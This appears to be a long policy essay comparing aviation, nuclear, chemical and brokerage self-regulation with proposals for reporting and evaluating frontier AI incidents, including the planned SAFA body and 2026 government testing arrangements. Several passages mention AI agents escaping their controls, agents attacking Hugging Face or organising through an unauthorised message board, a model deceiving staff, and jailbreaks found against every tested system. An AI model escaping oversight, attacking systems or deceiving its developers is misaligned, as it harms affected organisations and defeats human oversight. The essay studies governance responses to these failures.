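In 2007 the FAA and the airlines began to combine staff reports with flight recorder data in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). The recorders show how often crews make a mistake, and the reports can explain why. Airlines join voluntarily and agree with the FAA that nobody will use the data for punishment. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and publishes industry-wide results, so an airline can compare itself with the average without seeing a competitor's figures.

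The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) uses such data to choose safety measures by consensus, and its members carry them out voluntarily. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the team in the late 1990s. ASRS staff take part in its meetings, according to NASA (2021).

CAST aimed to cut the risk of death on US airline flights by 80% in ten years. According to the FAA, the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but the agency credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. In 2000, the FAA ordered airlines to install improved equipment that warns crews of rising terrain, which addresses accidents like TWA's. Nobody can say how much of the fall CAST caused, because there was no control group of similar airlines without it. ASIAS can explain very little of the fall because it started only near the end of the period. The figures are consistent with a consensus body making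 flying safer, but CAST's members included a regulator that could turn agreed measures into binding rules.

### What protected reports leave out

People choose whether to report to ASRS, so its totals can't show how common a danger is. NASA accepts this, but SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that users often treat the reports as a statistically valid sample anyway. The FAA's near-collision data from 1968 shows how such a sample can mislead. Most of the hazardous near misses that pilots reported occurred in congested airspace near large airports with air traffic control. But accident investigators found that most of that year's 38 collisions happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control.

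Some of that difference may be real, since controllers can stop a near miss from becoming a collision. But officials who ranked dangers by the number of reports could easily have concentrated on the wrong airports. Defenders of ASRS reply that it exists to find hazards rather than count them, and two reports were enough to expose the problem at Las Vegas.

Confidentiality also keeps facts from the public. Danish law exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, so a passenger can't use them to find out which airline has the most near misses. Denmark partly compensates by publishing statistics without names, and anyone can search the ASRS database. But when ASRS began, it left out aircraft models, so readers couldn't see whether a fault kept recurring in one of them. The usual defence, that without protection nobody would file the reports and the public would learn even less, holds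 only for reports that people would otherwise have withheld.

The dispute over whether immunity shields misconduct nearly ended the ASRS waiver in 1979. FAA administrator Langhorne Bond proposed to keep reporters' names secret but to punish violations the FAA discovered independently. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and lost another 116, about a quarter of the combined total, because of immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule.

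Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, answered that about 28% of the lost cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time. Supporters of immunity also pointed out that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement, and that none of the abuses had involved an accident or injury. They feared that pilots who weren't sure whether they had broken a rule would stop reporting.

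The two sides compromised. Until then, one report had protected everyone involved in an incident. From 1979 the waiver covered only the person who filed, and a pilot could use it only once, a limit the FAA later relaxed to once in five years. ASRS had been receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before the change. In 2023 it received 106,087, though online forms and reports forwarded from airlines' own schemes account for part of the growth. The system evidently survived narrower immunity, which weakens the claim that any limit on protection would stop people reporting.

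The evidence on candour is mixed. About 70% of early ASRS reports revealed human error, and a NASA official told Congress that people often admitted mistakes to ASRS that they would admit to nobody else. Bond countered that observers or other third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, also says that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking rules, so those reporters have no violation to confess.

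### What would carry over to AI

Confidentiality protects a pilot because thousands of others could have filed the same report. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders when it reformed its law, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. If one of them reported that hundreds of its agents had organised an attack through an unauthorised message board, and the agency withheld the company's name, rivals might well guess which company it was unless the agency also removed the details engineers need. A scheme for companies therefore has to rely more on limiting the consequences of a report than on hiding who filed it.

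Engineers are more like pilots, because there are many of them and they often see problems first. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and an AI agency could take reports from developers' staff, cloud providers and customers. But the FAA can remove pilots' main fear, which is losing their licence, because it controls licensing. AI engineers need no licence and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over trade secrets, so their protection has to restrain their employer.

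California's SB 53 bars retaliation against certain employees who work on catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators. But neither the employee protections nor the safe harbours would make it safer for a company to report its own failure. The table compares SB 53 and the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the draft industry scheme, with their aviation counterparts.

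| | ASRS | Denmark | SB 53 | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | Yes, with a fine for silence | Yes, with fines for large developers | Only for those who join |
| Recipient | NASA | Aviation regulator | Office of Emergency Services | Industry body |
| Confidentiality | NASA removes the reporter's identity | Disclosure is an offence | Exempt from public records requests | First report confidential; a public one may follow |
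| Can officials use the report against the reporter? | No, except for crimes and accidents | No, within limits | Yes | Nothing in the draft could prevent it |
| Waiver of penalties | For most inadvertent violations | For most timely reports | None | None |

California could move closer to the Danish system by barring officials from using a timely report as evidence against the developer that filed it. Prosecutors could still rely on logs, witnesses and other evidence they obtained independently. The exceptions would be difficult to apply. If a company had ignored an earlier warning, as California alleges OpenAI did in June 2026, a court might have to decide whether the company made an honest mistake or was grossly negligent before anyone knew whether the protection applied.

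Confidentiality and immunity also help only with problems that staff recognise. American hospitals missed most of their reportable events because staff did not see them as harm from care. Immunity would not have changed that, but a list of reportable events, like Denmark's, might have.

Lawsuits are a harder obstacle for AI companies than for pilots. The ASRS waiver protects pilots from FAA penalties but not from lawsuits by injured passengers. This has mattered little, because ASRS excludes accidents from its protections and most near misses give nobody a reason to sue. The closest AI equivalent to a near miss is an agent that escapes its controls but never leaves its developer's systems. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had a victim and was more like an accident. Aviation's experience therefore supports protected reporting of contained escapes more than immunity for break-ins, but SB 53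 leaves out most contained escapes.

AI developers compete with one another, so sharing incident reports carries an antitrust risk that pilots don't face. A warning about a technical flaw is unlikely to cause trouble by itself, but a report could also reveal to rivals when a developer plans to release a model. If several developers then agreed to delay their releases until they had fixed the flaw, customers or competition authorities might treat this as an agreement to restrict supply. Developers could reduce the risk by sending reports to a neutral body that shares only the technical lesson, much as MITRE does for airlines.

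Congress could also grant an exemption. In 2015 it protected companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits when they exchanged information about cyber threats, although it gave the law an expiry date. The law covered signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them. It might have protected a company that described how an agent broke into a network, but probably not one that reported that its model had deceived the company's staff.

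## Can an industry body discipline its own members?

Legal protection can encourage companies to report, but an industry body also has to deal with members that stay silent or ignore its standards. American nuclear operators have managed this fairly well since 1979. The chemical industry did worse in the first decade of its main safety and environmental programme, when no outsider checked companies' work and the trade association expelled no members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a self-regulatory organisation for AI (an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a regulator's supervision). Their model is the body that regulates American stockbrokers, which gets most of its power from federal law.

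### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread the state of the reactor. They recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months later, those operators faced a similar fault and made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

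American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the country belongs to it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of the institute, Joseph Rees explains that they founded it because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every plant. Each company therefore had a stake in how the worst operator behaved.

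INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who watch the staff at work for roughly two weeks rather than relying on the plant's own paperwork. INPO then rates the plant. Rees describes a closed annual meeting where the chief executives learn how one another's plants have performed. An executive whose plant is near the bottom has to sit among people who understand what the rating means and who could suffer from an accident at that plant.

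INPO also studies reports of unusual events, sends the lessons to plants, and checks during later visits whether the plants have acted on them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, separately requires operators to report many kinds of events, so INPO never had to rely on voluntary reports alone.

Two outside institutions strengthen INPO's position. The utilities' own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs money. The NRC can fine a plant or shut it down, which INPO cannot do, so an executive who ignores INPO's private criticism risks a public penalty later.

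The public sees little of this. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* that the NRC could withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily and in confidence. The secrecy may help INPO's teams get frank answers, but it also keeps people living near a plant from finding out its rating.

Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, and no comparable group of American plants stayed outside INPO. INPO's evaluations and the NRC's inspections both missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The owner later accepted that prosecutors could prove its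 employees had misled the NRC.

### The failure at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. Rees recounts that INPO criticised the plant's management repeatedly in the 1980s. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, promised improvements but changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

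INPO had much more influence after the shutdown. The company needed a convincing recovery plan before it could restart the plant, and INPO judged the early efforts inadequate. In January 1988 INPO's president sent the company a scathing letter that blamed senior management, and soon afterwards the company's president and chairman announced they were leaving. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

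Peer pressure alone had failed for years at Peach Bottom, which is evidence against the idea that embarrassment in front of fellow executives is enough. But the NRC had also been inspecting the plant, and its shutdown order did not tell the owner how to fix a bad management culture. INPO knew what was wrong but needed the NRC's authority to make the owner listen.

### Responsible Care before and after outside checks

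The chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island was a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988. Members had to promise to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and process safety.

Early Responsible Care had almost none of INPO's means of enforcement. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which required no outside verification and expelled nobody for falling short.

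Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed more than 3,000 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. For each facility, they added up releases of toxic chemicals, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones, and compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size in that line of business. This let them measure whether a facility was becoming cleaner relative to similar ones.

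King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care had sped up improvement among its members, who improved more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that membership gave companies a good reputation whether or not they did the work, so a company with a pollution problem had an extra reason to join and little reason to change. The study can't prove this, because companies chose whether to join and may have differed in ways the data did not show.

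Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for that choice in two studies that they published in 2013. Their results point in opposite directions:

| Outcome | Years | Members' plants compared with similar non-members' plants |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity-weighted pollution | 1988–2001 | 15.9% higher |
| Accidents | 1988–2005 | 69.3% fewer, or about three fewer a year per 100 plants |

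An explosion at a plant does much of its harm to the company itself, whereas pollution does most of its harm to the neighbours. A programme without sanctions might therefore help companies do what they already had reason to do, but fail where their interests diverge from the public's. That would be more encouraging for sharing technical advice about AI failures than for incident reporting, where companies have an interest in free-riding that the public does not share.

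The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, later made outside certification a condition of membership, starting in 2005. The two 2013 studies can't show whether outside checks solved the problem, because the pollution data stop before that change and the accident data stop in the year it began. A direct test would compare the change in members' performance after 2005 with the change among non-members.

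Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because a 1986 federal law required facilities to report their toxic releases, whether or not they belonged to the association. Without those figures, outsiders would have had only members' own accounts of their progress. AI has no comparable record of incidents that covers both members and non-members.

### How FINRA binds stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. The industry funds it, but the Securities Exchange Act gives it powers that neither INPO nor Responsible Care has.

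A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA. If a firm resigns or loses its membership, the law bars it from most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most new FINRA rules and can change existing ones. It can also punish FINRA for failing to enforce them.

FINRA can demand documents and testimony, inspect a firm's books, impose fines, suspend people and expel firms. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Firms also have to report certain events to FINRA, such as customer complaints alleging theft, within 30 days of when they knew or should have known about them. The phrase "should have known" prevents a firm from postponing its deadline by declining to look into a problem. California's SB 53 doesn't include that phrase and counts its deadline from when a developer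 discovers an incident.

FINRA's fines work mainly because its members need to stay in business. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Fiero v. FINRA*, that FINRA had no authority to sue to collect its disciplinary fines. A brokerage that wants to keep trading will still pay, since it can otherwise lose its membership, but a firm that has already left the industry has much less reason to.

Because FINRA is a private body, it faces a constitutional problem when it uses its strongest sanction, expulsion. It accused Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, of misusing customers' money, and in 2023 it sought to expel the firm through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that this was unconstitutional. A private body may help the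 government regulate an industry, but a government agency has to remain in charge, and an expelled firm might go out of business before a later review could help it.

The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or Alpine's deadline to request review had passed. This preliminary ruling covered only immediate expulsion and left FINRA's other powers in place. If Congress made a private body's approval a condition of selling an AI model, a developer could use the same reasoning to demand government review before a ban took effect.

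### When expulsion deters silence

A small addition to the earlier model of a company's decision to report shows why compulsory membership matters. Let V be the value of membership to a company, and r the chance that the body expels a member it catches hiding an incident. The company then reports if

q(D′ + F + rV) > D − B

The hypothetical company from earlier had a 30% chance of discovery (q), a loss of $30 million if outsiders found the incident (D′) and a net cost of reporting of $18 million (D − B). If the industry body cannot fine its members, F is zero and the company reports only if rV exceeds $30 million.

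| What membership is worth | Chance of expulsion if caught | Expected cost of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million in reputation | 50% | 0.3 × (30 + 10) = $12 million | Stay silent |
| $1 billion, because the law requires membership | 50% | 0.3 × (30 + 500) = $159 million | Report |
| $1 billion, but the body rarely expels anyone | 2% | 0.3 × (30 + 20) = $15 million | Stay silent |

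In the first case, even certain expulsion wouldn't make the company report, because it would rather lose $20 million in reputation. In the other two, the company would break even between reporting and not reporting at a 3% chance of expulsion.

Expulsion also leaves a voluntary body with less complete reporting, because the expelled company can keep running its models without reporting to that body. When FINRA, a compulsory body, expels a brokerage, the brokerage has to stop most of its business, so it has little left to report.

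### Hassabis's proposal for AI

Several people proposed copying FINRA in 2026. One writer proposed a federally supervised body of this kind in April and later published an account in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Google adopted the structure in June and called it a frontier AI regulatory organisation. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* specifies federal oversight.

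On 14 July Hassabis set out his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would establish a standards body under federal oversight. AI companies would probably provide most of its funding so that it could afford expert staff and large amounts of computing power. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. The rules could apply to models from any country, whether or not their developers released the weights.

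At first, developers would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before its release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

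Under Hassabis's plan, the body would therefore start without FINRA's main source of power and gain it later. During the voluntary stage, a developer could release a model that had failed the tests. The essay doesn't say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory, and the companies paying for the body might have reasons to delay that decision. A binding requirement would also probably need an act of Congress, as FINRA's does.

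Hassabis's essay covers evaluation in much more detail than incident reporting. He expects developers to work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release, but he doesn't define a reportable incident or set a deadline for reporting one. He wants the body to encourage other practices, such as vetting key staff, but not require them. An agent that escaped during training, months before any release, might never come up in a review of the finished model.

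Hassabis wanted independent members to have a majority on the board. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said they could include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and that industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. He hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

Other AI leaders welcomed the plan. TechCentral reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft called it important and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), although his colleague Amodei had asked for a federal agency that could block a release from the start.

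### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The government's role soon became the main obstacle. In July the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, but a draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Li (李) links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

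OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By the start of December, there had been no public sign of a launch.

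Most of what is known about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and the companies could still change the plan. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four jobs for the new body:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
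- deciding what qualifications independent auditors need
- explaining how developers should carry out their voluntary safety promises

The working group hadn't agreed whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought it should, because they doubted that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

The public accounts leave out the details that matter most for discipline, including a reporting threshold, a deadline and a rule on who would see the reports. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies hadn't set out any enforcement powers. There is also no published budget or rule for dividing board seats.

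The names under discussion suggest that the founders want people with standing in both political parties. For chief executive, the group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, was on a shortlist for chair. According to Li, the group had not yet approached some of the candidates, so these names are weak evidence of who will run SAFA.

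| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | No law requires it, but their insurer does | Only to belong to the trade association | Yes, by statute | No at first; models might later have to pass its tests | No |
| Who checks members? | INPO's own teams | Each company checks itself | FINRA's examiners | The body and federal agencies | Outside auditors and testers; SAFA's own role undecided |
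| Incident reporting | Shares lessons; the NRC requires many reports | No outside check on completeness | Compulsory, usually within 30 days | No rule in the essay | Guidelines, not yet public |
| Sanctions | Ratings, peer pressure, higher premiums | None in practice | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market at the later stage | Not set out |
| Backstop | NRC | None for the programme's own codes | SEC | Federal government | None |

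### The case for starting without the government

SAFA's supporters can point out that Congress is slow. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would build voluntary standards "with or without government support". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he adds that these standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. A common reporting form and list of reportable events could be ready for Congress or a regulator to adopt later.

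The companies have money and expertise that government testers lack. They might also agree on a broader definition of an incident than the one in SB 53, which, in the state's view, did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Lehane wants a legal duty to notify outside organisations promptly in writing when a model gets round their security without authorisation and materially accesses, changes or destroys their protected systems or confidential information. If SAFA adopted that definition, its members would have to notify the affected organisation even if nobody was hurt.

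AI developers may also suffer from each other's failures to some extent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California's governor proposed stricter rules for the whole industry. That gives Google and Anthropic a reason to care how OpenAI runs its tests. But their interests are less closely tied than those of nuclear operators were, because an AI developer can gain customers from a rival's troubles. Most American utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly, whereas a company that stops using OpenAI's models can switch to Anthropic's the same day.

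### FINRA without the SEC

Critics object that SAFA would copy FINRA's self-government without the government oversight above it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues generally that private evaluators can never replace a public authority that can step in when they fail. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI also calls for government approval of any private evaluator. Without a public authority to step in, a member that ignored SAFA would face about the same consequences as one that ignored Responsible Care in the 1990s.

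SAFA would find it particularly hard to expel a founder. If its three founders paid equal shares, expelling one would cost it a third of the founders' funding and might end its access to one of the world's most capable sets of models. The other two would also be judging a direct competitor. They might be too lenient because they expected the same treatment later, or too harsh because they stood to gain its customers.

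A harsh decision could lead to an antitrust lawsuit. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone connections to two Texas securities firms without giving the firms a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied, even though federal law gave the exchange a duty to regulate its members. SAFA would have no such duty under federal law. It could probably publish standards safely, but a joint decision to deny a rival computing power or customers would be much riskier. Federal supervision would therefore help a self-regulator defend its sanctions as well as keep it honest.

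Some rivals think the danger is too much power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to letting those companies write them. Axios expects certification to be much harder for start-ups and open-source projects than for large developers.

The membership plans don't settle that argument. Li reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though SAFA could cover them if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out spares them the cost but lowers coverage and lets others set standards that may later apply to them. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing association for sharing warnings, doubted that another body would solve the problem and said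 companies and officials sometimes create new institutions in response to public concern.

Industry funding could weaken SAFA even if outsiders held most board seats. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare such funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They propose paying for standards writing entirely with money from outside the industry. Developers would fund shared testing equipment, and each would sign an agreement tying several years of funding to continued access to its models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

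A contract of that kind could give SAFA some binding authority without a new law. Members could agree to pay a fixed sum for hiding an incident, to let an arbitrator settle disputes, and to keep sharing records for a year after leaving. Insurers could also charge more to cover a developer that lacked SAFA's approval, as the utilities' insurer does for plants with poor INPO ratings. Both methods require companies to accept the terms before anything goes wrong, and a developer with enough cash might do without the insurance.

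Restoring the government's role would create other difficulties. A Lawfare podcast with Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, raised the question of whether a private AI regulator under federal oversight would be constitutional. The Alpine ruling suggests that it could be, provided officials can review the regulator's most severe decisions before they take effect. That review would require staff who understand the tests, and some of SAFA's planners already doubt that CAISI has enough such staff.

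## Does authority over developers make shared evaluations more reliable?

An official who has to confirm or overturn an industry body's decision about a model relies on tests of that model. The tests are more trustworthy if the testers have access to the model and its records, don't gain or lose by what they find, use a method that would give another competent team a similar result, and are free to publish. A government with power over developers can order access and stop the company from choosing its own tester. It has more trouble prescribing a good method, and it may itself want to keep the results secret.

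### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many of them must submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm, which they traditionally chose and paid themselves, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 factories, published in 2013. They put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under a reformed system:

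1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and measured the pollution again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the factory was emitting. They reported 7% of factories over the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but 59% were over it in the repeat measurements. Out of 100 factories, 93 received a clean report but only 41 were within the limit, so at most 44% of the clean reports were correct.

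Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. That figure averages several pollutants, but if it held for particulates, about 80% of reports of compliance would have been correct. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their personal honesty.

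The researchers made all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment by the same four economists, which tested a simpler use of authority. The regulator roughly doubled its inspections of some Gujarat factories, choosing the extra visits at random, and those factories complied only slightly more. The regulator had focused its ordinary inspections on the factories it suspected most, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters.

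### Would the same reform work for AI?

AI evaluators face a similar conflict of interest, because a developer that dislikes a finding can hire someone else next time. Requiring audits by law, as Illinois will from 2028, doesn't remove the conflict if the developer picks the auditor. The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord both leave that choice to the developer.

Some features of the Gujarat experiment would be hard to copy:

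- An engineer can measure a chimney twice and expect similar readings. An evaluator who fails to make a model do something dangerous may have found a safe model or may not have tried hard enough, and a repeat test could fail for the same reason.
- Gujarat had many auditors to choose from. Suppose five organisations in the world can test a model for help with biological weapons, two have recently worked for its developer, and one lacks the necessary security clearance. Random assignment would then mean a draw between two.
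- The factories had a legal duty to submit audits to a regulator that could close them. An AI developer without such a duty could turn away an evaluator it hadn't chosen.

Repeat checks would carry over best. If a shared body reran one in five automated tests, an evaluator who misreported five results would escape detection about a third of the time (0.8^5). Red-teaming is harder to repeat, but the body could review logs of what the testers tried.

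Regulators could also run an AI version of the experiment. For each new model, one evaluator chosen by the developer and one chosen by lot could carry out the same tests, and a third team could check their work. If the evaluators chosen by developers wrongly cleared 30% of models and those chosen by lot wrongly cleared 6%, a simple comparison would need about 40 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Regulators could collect that many over a few years, but detecting a smaller difference would take many more.

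California has focused on vetting evaluators. SB 813 deals with how private organisations are designated to assess AI models, and it does not require developers to use them. The version State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 offered an incentive instead. A certificate from a designated organisation would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The attorney general would designate the organisations and could withdraw the designation.

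That design could increase the number of evaluations, but it shares a weakness with Gujarat's old system. A developer would choose its certifier, and legal protection would make the certificate more valuable, so a lenient certifier could attract customers. The attorney general's power to withdraw a designation would counter this only if the state found out about the leniency.

Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Complaints would help most when an employee or customer could see that something was wrong, but the false reports in Gujarat looked normal until someone measured the pollution again.

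### What two institutes obtain by agreement

The main government testers in the United States and Britain rely on developers' consent. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the American tester, test models before release, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements from 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, although it had no permanent basis in law. The total doesn't show how deeply CAISI examined each model or whether any developer changed anything as a result.

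The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has no legal right to developers' models, but it has made substantial findings through voluntary access. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI reported in December 2025 that over two years of research it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its testers needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) at first, but several hours after successive generations of models.

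President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary channel in the United States. Under the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process has four main steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
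3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. A shorter window delays companies less but leaves testers less time to find flaws. The framework covers hacking and other national security concerns, so a government review could clear a model without considering whether it gives bad medical advice, for example.

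A developer that needs the government's goodwill may still find it hard to refuse its requests. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a smaller group of users. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing trusted partners to harm companies in conflict with the administration.

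### Britain's loss of early access

In September 2026 a US government request was enough to interrupt Britain's testing of new AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports, citing Politico, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and two in the GPT-6 range, all launched on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

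AISI had already been unable to test one model that month. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. It isn't clear whether Anthropic decided this itself or acted on an earlier American request.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would be able to test the latest models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes the earlier position as a policy requiring White House approval. Reuters's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) calls it a request. No account names a law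 that the companies would have broken by sharing their models anyway.

Excluding one institute can make a flaw more likely to be missed, even when another institute remains. Suppose two institutes each have a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they search independently, at least one will find it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), so excluding one lowers the chance by 24 percentage points. The loss would be smaller if both used the same methods and overlooked the same things.

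Britain could pass a law requiring developers to give AISI early access to models they want to sell there. The law would give AISI a firmer claim to access than a voluntary agreement, but American developers could face conflicting demands from two governments and might delay their British releases. Narayan did not claim that the new arrangement would last, and told Bloomberg that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

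### The order that stopped Claude Fable 5

The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best-documented American case of a government stopping a model, though much of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter reaches Anthropic, which disables both models for all users |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
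| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Users begin to regain access to Fable 5 |

The letter ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could ensure compliance only by blocking access for everyone.

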